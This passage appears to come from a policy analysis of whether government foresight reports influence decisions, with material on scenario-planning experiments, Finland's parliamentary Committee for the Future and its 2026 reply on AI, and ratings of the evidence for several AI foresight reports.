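Delay is one reason it is hard to tell whether a foresight report changed policy. Suppose a foresight unit warns in 2026 that firms have stopped training accountants, a professional body says the same in 2028, and the government pays for training places in 2030. The unit and the professional body can both claim credit, and the minister may not remember either warning. Because the reports are advisory, officials do not have to record when they follow one.

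Another reason is that the people who report success usually did the work themselves. According to case studies by the School of International Futures, Policy Horizons Canada measures its influence through feedback from its steering committee and from users in ministries, and through demand for its services. These measures can show that officials like the work, but not that it changed their decisions. The School also sells foresight advice, so its admission that the evidence is thin is more convincing than praise would be.

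Good results after foresight work don't prove that foresight caused them. The School of International Futures points out that Singapore, which has practised foresight for decades, recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. But Singapore also had large financial reserves. Research on companies has a similar problem, because successful firms may be more likely to have the time and money for scenarios. Oinonen (2025) notes in *How does foresight create impact*, a thesis on Finland's social insurance agency, that public bodies lack even the usual business measures of performance.

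### Experiments on whether scenarios change judgements

Experiments avoid some of these problems by recording what people think before and after they use scenarios. Early experiments used students and gave conflicting results. In one, business students became less confident in their forecasts, while in another, psychology students became more confident.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with experts advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. Before a one-day workshop, each expert recorded whether the agency should make each investment and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to different scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group discussed its scenario,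 gave points to the investments that would be useful in it and vetoed those that would be wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again, and a third time after seeing the results from the other scenarios.

By the end of the day, experts at a state transport department had changed 55 per cent of their judgements, and experts at an ocean port had changed 70 per cent. Average confidence at the port rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. The high rates of change are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include small shifts in certainty and there was no control group to show how many answers would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice.

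At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after using one scenario. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Across all investments, 47 per cent of the changes were in favour and 53 per cent against. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent were in favour, and when it had found one wasteful, 69 per cent were against. Each difference amounts to only about ten more changes in the expected direction than the averages would predict. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the rest.

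Spending a morning on one scenario shifted some experts' advice about the real future towards what would suit that scenario. If officials respond the same way, the choice of scenarios matters, because the exercise won't prompt them to prepare for a future it leaves out.

In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended ways to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations that committed money to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This shift toward flexibility may be the most useful effect for gradual change, since a hospital with a two-year contract for AI can change course more easily than one with a ten-year contract. But Phadnis and colleagues did not measure how long any of the effects lasted, and their experts did not have to answer for their advice.

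### Finland's duty to respond

Finland's government must present a report on the future to parliament in every four-year term, and parliament must reply. The practice began in 1993, during a severe recession that had caught the country unprepared. A 17-member Committee for the Future, drawn from the parties in proportion to their seats, prepares the reply. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000 by 96 votes to 73.

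The reply can include resolutions, which become instructions to the government once the full parliament approves them. The government then reports every year on what it has done about each one. A resolution stays in force until the committee withdraws it, even if an election brings in a different government. Resolutions therefore suit slow change, because a new minister cannot drop an issue by ignoring the last government's report.

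For *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) studied the committee's documents and carried out 14 interviews, nearly all with its current or former members and parliamentary officials. They concluded that the committee's influence was largely indirect. Interviewees recalled that ideas from its reports on welfare reform, digital education and population later appeared in government programmes. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee, and one of them, Juha Sipilä, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. This is plausible evidence of conceptual use, although a politician who already cared about a subject might have pursued it both in the committee and in office.

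The same study found serious weaknesses. Many resolutions were so general that several ministries shared responsibility for them, which made them hard to carry out or monitor. The committee usually finished its reply near the end of the term, when parliament was busy with other matters. Between 2000 and 2018 it issued 82 opinions on government documents, only one of which concerned legislation. Koskimaa and Raunio wrote that some observers could reasonably see the committee as a "harmless sideshow".

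A later study, *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025), compared how often MPs talked about the future in the main chamber before, during and after serving on the committee. This helps separate the committee's effect from the possibility that it attracts people who already think about the long term. Members said roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members, or one in 35 minutes of speaking if a sentence takes seven seconds. The effect is statistically significant but small, and more talk about the future need not lead to different laws.

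Finland's foresight system may have the least effect on ordinary lawmaking. According to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, which compare how well governments work, Finnish officials routinely assess the impact of new laws, but the law does not require them to analyse long-term effects. They tend to write the assessments to help a bill pass, and the assessments rarely lead to significant changes. This is close to symbolic use, even though Finland has some of the world's strongest foresight institutions. The OECD's *Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (2021) also names a "strategic foresight impact gap" among six main challenges for the Finnish government.

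The Finnish government's 2009 report on the future, which dealt with climate change, is the one good candidate for direct use. According to Wilenius, it set Finland's first long-term target for reducing emissions, examined cuts of at least 80 per cent and used scenarios unusually heavily for a government report. Anyone can check whether a government has set a target, so this is stronger evidence than a claim that readers found a report helpful. But other European governments were setting climate targets at about the same time, and Finland might have set one without any scenarios. Evaluations of the report included a survey of participants and a self-assessment by the team responsible for it.

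### The Finnish reply of 2026

In September 2025 the Finnish government, the Valtioneuvosto, published *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), the first part of its latest foresight report, which includes AI. Staff from all the ministries wrote it, and about 300 people took part in 40 public dialogues. One of its four scenarios for 2045 describes a world of technology giants. Democracy and the rule of law are among its 14 critical uncertainties, and in one possible outcome large companies control both.

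The committee consulted dozens of experts for its reply, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). The experts considered the foresight work systematic and of high quality, but many found it too general. It gave no probabilities, which they said made it harder to set priorities, and it did not say what government, companies or voluntary organisations should do in each scenario. Some experts added that it described the future in terms of states and large structures and neglected people's everyday lives. Changes within Finland, such as declining trust or strained relations between generations, received less attention than world politics, an imbalance also found in the EU's scenarios.

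Even with a formal procedure, many politicians did not take part. Sixteen other committees could comment on the government's report, and seven did. The finance committee, which deals with the budget, did not comment. When the reply reached the full parliament, the speaker initially reserved at most an hour for the debate, according to the Eduskunta's record.

On 27 May 2026, Parliament adopted a position aimed at improving the timing of the reports, set out in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026). In future, the government should finish the broad scenario report about a year before an election, so that the report can inform the next government's programme. The parties forming that government could then choose one priority for the future during their negotiations. A second report on that priority would follow at the start of the term, early enough for the government to begin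 acting on it before the next election.

In the same decision, parliament tells the government to prepare better for the changes that AI will bring. It names no ministry, measure or date, so almost anything from a new law to a training course could satisfy it. The instruction about timing is much easier to check. Parliament had also passed earlier resolutions asking the government to change how it prepared the report, and the ministries followed them in preparing the 2025 report. There is therefore better evidence that parliament's resolutions change how Finland does foresight than that they change other policies.

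### Conditions for use, and why slow change rarely meets them

These studies associate several conditions with the use of foresight. The easiest for officials to meet is probably having staff who know how to apply scenarios. Canada trained 150 new public servants in one programme and 80 in another. The School of International Futures heard in its interviews that policymakers trust figures and projections from the past more than stories about the future, and training also helps with this.

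Foresight also needs a sponsor with authority. In Canada, interviewees considered support from the Privy Council Office crucial, because it connects foresight with ordinary policymaking. A sponsor is harder to find for slow changes that fall outside every ministry's remit, such as the loss of skills. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* identifies policy silos, cultural barriers and weak evaluation as obstacles to building foresight into government.

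The sponsor must then receive the work before a decision. This is probably the hardest condition for work on slow change to meet, because nothing forces a decision on a particular day. Even a foreseeable emergency may not prompt action. Many governments had included pandemics in their foresight and planning before 2020, but the School of International Futures found that they had failed to act on the implications. A gradual loss of skills does not produce an emergency that would put the subject back on the agenda.

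Officials can tie action on gradual change to an existing deadline. In Singapore, a foresight unit in the finance ministry works to build thinking about the future into ministries' budgets, which are set regularly even when nothing dramatic has happened. Contract renewals can also serve as deadlines. If a health service must renew its AI contracts in 2030, it could require hospitals to report in 2029 how many staff can still do the work without the software. The renewal would then depend on a figure that nobody in particular would otherwise have worried about.

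A duty to respond can also make up for the lack of a deadline, but many laws only require someone to write or consider something. Since 1974, a rule of the US House of Representatives has required most of its standing committees to do forecasting. People interviewed for the School's review said that very few do, and that nobody holds the committees to account for it. A 2020 New Zealand law requires the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term threats and opportunities every three years. A law in Wales requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Finland goes further by requiring an answer and a yearly account of what followed, but the answer still tends to be vague when the resolution is vague.

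Finally, foresight needs protection from political displeasure, which can conflict with the need for a powerful sponsor. Malaysia had two studies of the country in 2050. The prime minister launched one in 2017, and a new government ended it the next year. The other, by the national academy of sciences, survived the change of government and became the basis for the national science policy for 2021 to 2030, according to the School of International Futures. The American group that wrote Global Trends lacked the academy's distance from politicians.

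Independence has a drawback too. Finland's committee is secure partly because it threatens no one. Koskimaa and Raunio argue that it might start to split along party lines, like other committees, if it took on divisive subjects, but might lose any real purpose if it avoided them. The loss of jobs or political influence to AI would be divisive in most countries. A possible compromise is to give a body secure funding and have it report to parliament as a whole, as Finland does with Sitra, its public fund for studying the future. Ministers could still ignore such a body's advice, but they would find it harder to shut it down.

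### How strong the evidence is for each AI report

None of the reports has strong evidence of direct use, meaning a changed decision that an outsider can trace to the scenarios. In the list below, evidence is moderate if a report's use is documented or its timing clearly matches the dates of policies. Evidence is weak if it rests on the producer's own account or on a resemblance between a report and a policy.

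- UK, 2023 set: There is weak evidence of direct use, all of it from GO-Science.
- UK, 2026 set: There is moderate evidence of use by the health department, but none of a changed decision.
- US, *Global Trends 2040*: There is weak evidence of conceptual use, based on a resemblance to President Biden's security strategy.
- EU, Resilience 2.0: There is moderate evidence of symbolic use, because many of the policies came first.
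- OECD: There is moderate evidence of conceptual use, from the senior officials' meeting in 2024.
- Canada, 2026 scenarios: There is weak evidence of conceptual use, based on deputy ministers' involvement in the project.
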